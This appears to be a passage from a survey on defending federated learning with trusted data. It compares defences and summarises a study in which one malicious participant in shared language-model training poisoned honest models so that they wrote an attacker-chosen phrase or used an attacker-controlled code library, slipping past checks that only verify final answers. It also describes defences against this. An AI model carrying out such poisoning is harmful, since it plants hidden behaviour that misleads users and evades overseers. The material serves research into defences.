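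| Mai and colleagues | More than half of clients in some tests | 900 examples | Only roughly | Two tested kinds, without a proof |
| Yang and colleagues' defence | K flipped labels, 30 percent in the main tests | None | Not applicable | Any choice of K labels |

Kritharakis and colleagues come closest to the semi-verified model, because they assume the trusted data come from the same distribution as the honest clients' data. But they exclude collusion, which the theory allows. Mai and colleagues relax the requirement on the trusted data but offer no guarantee. The malicious clients in their experiments either reversed their updates or trained on systematically wrong labels, and a more careful attacker might do more damage. According to *FedGuard* (2025), existing defences still struggle when a high percentage of clients are malicious, different attacks occur at once, and the clients' data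 vary widely.

Trusted data also protect mainly against damage that they can reveal. A client's model that behaves normally except when it encounters a trigger would have a low loss on ordinary trusted data, so the server would include it in the average. A server with no trusted photographs of frogs also cannot directly check what the model has learned about frogs.

Even an unlimited supply of automatic checks can leave such a gap. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a form of shared training in which language models learn from one another's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. An automatic check rewards solutions that have a correct final answer, or whose code passes its tests, but ignores most of the reasoning. One of the four participants was malicious and added extra content to its correct solutions. Within about 40 rounds of training, nearly all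 the honest models' solutions contained an arbitrary phrase chosen by the attacker. In another experiment, more than half of the honest models' programs used a code library that the attacker could control.

Blagoev and colleagues then tested two defences that examine the whole solution. One checks how likely the shared model is to write it, and the other uses a second language model to judge it. These stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long solutions, because a long but correct solution may not be an attack.
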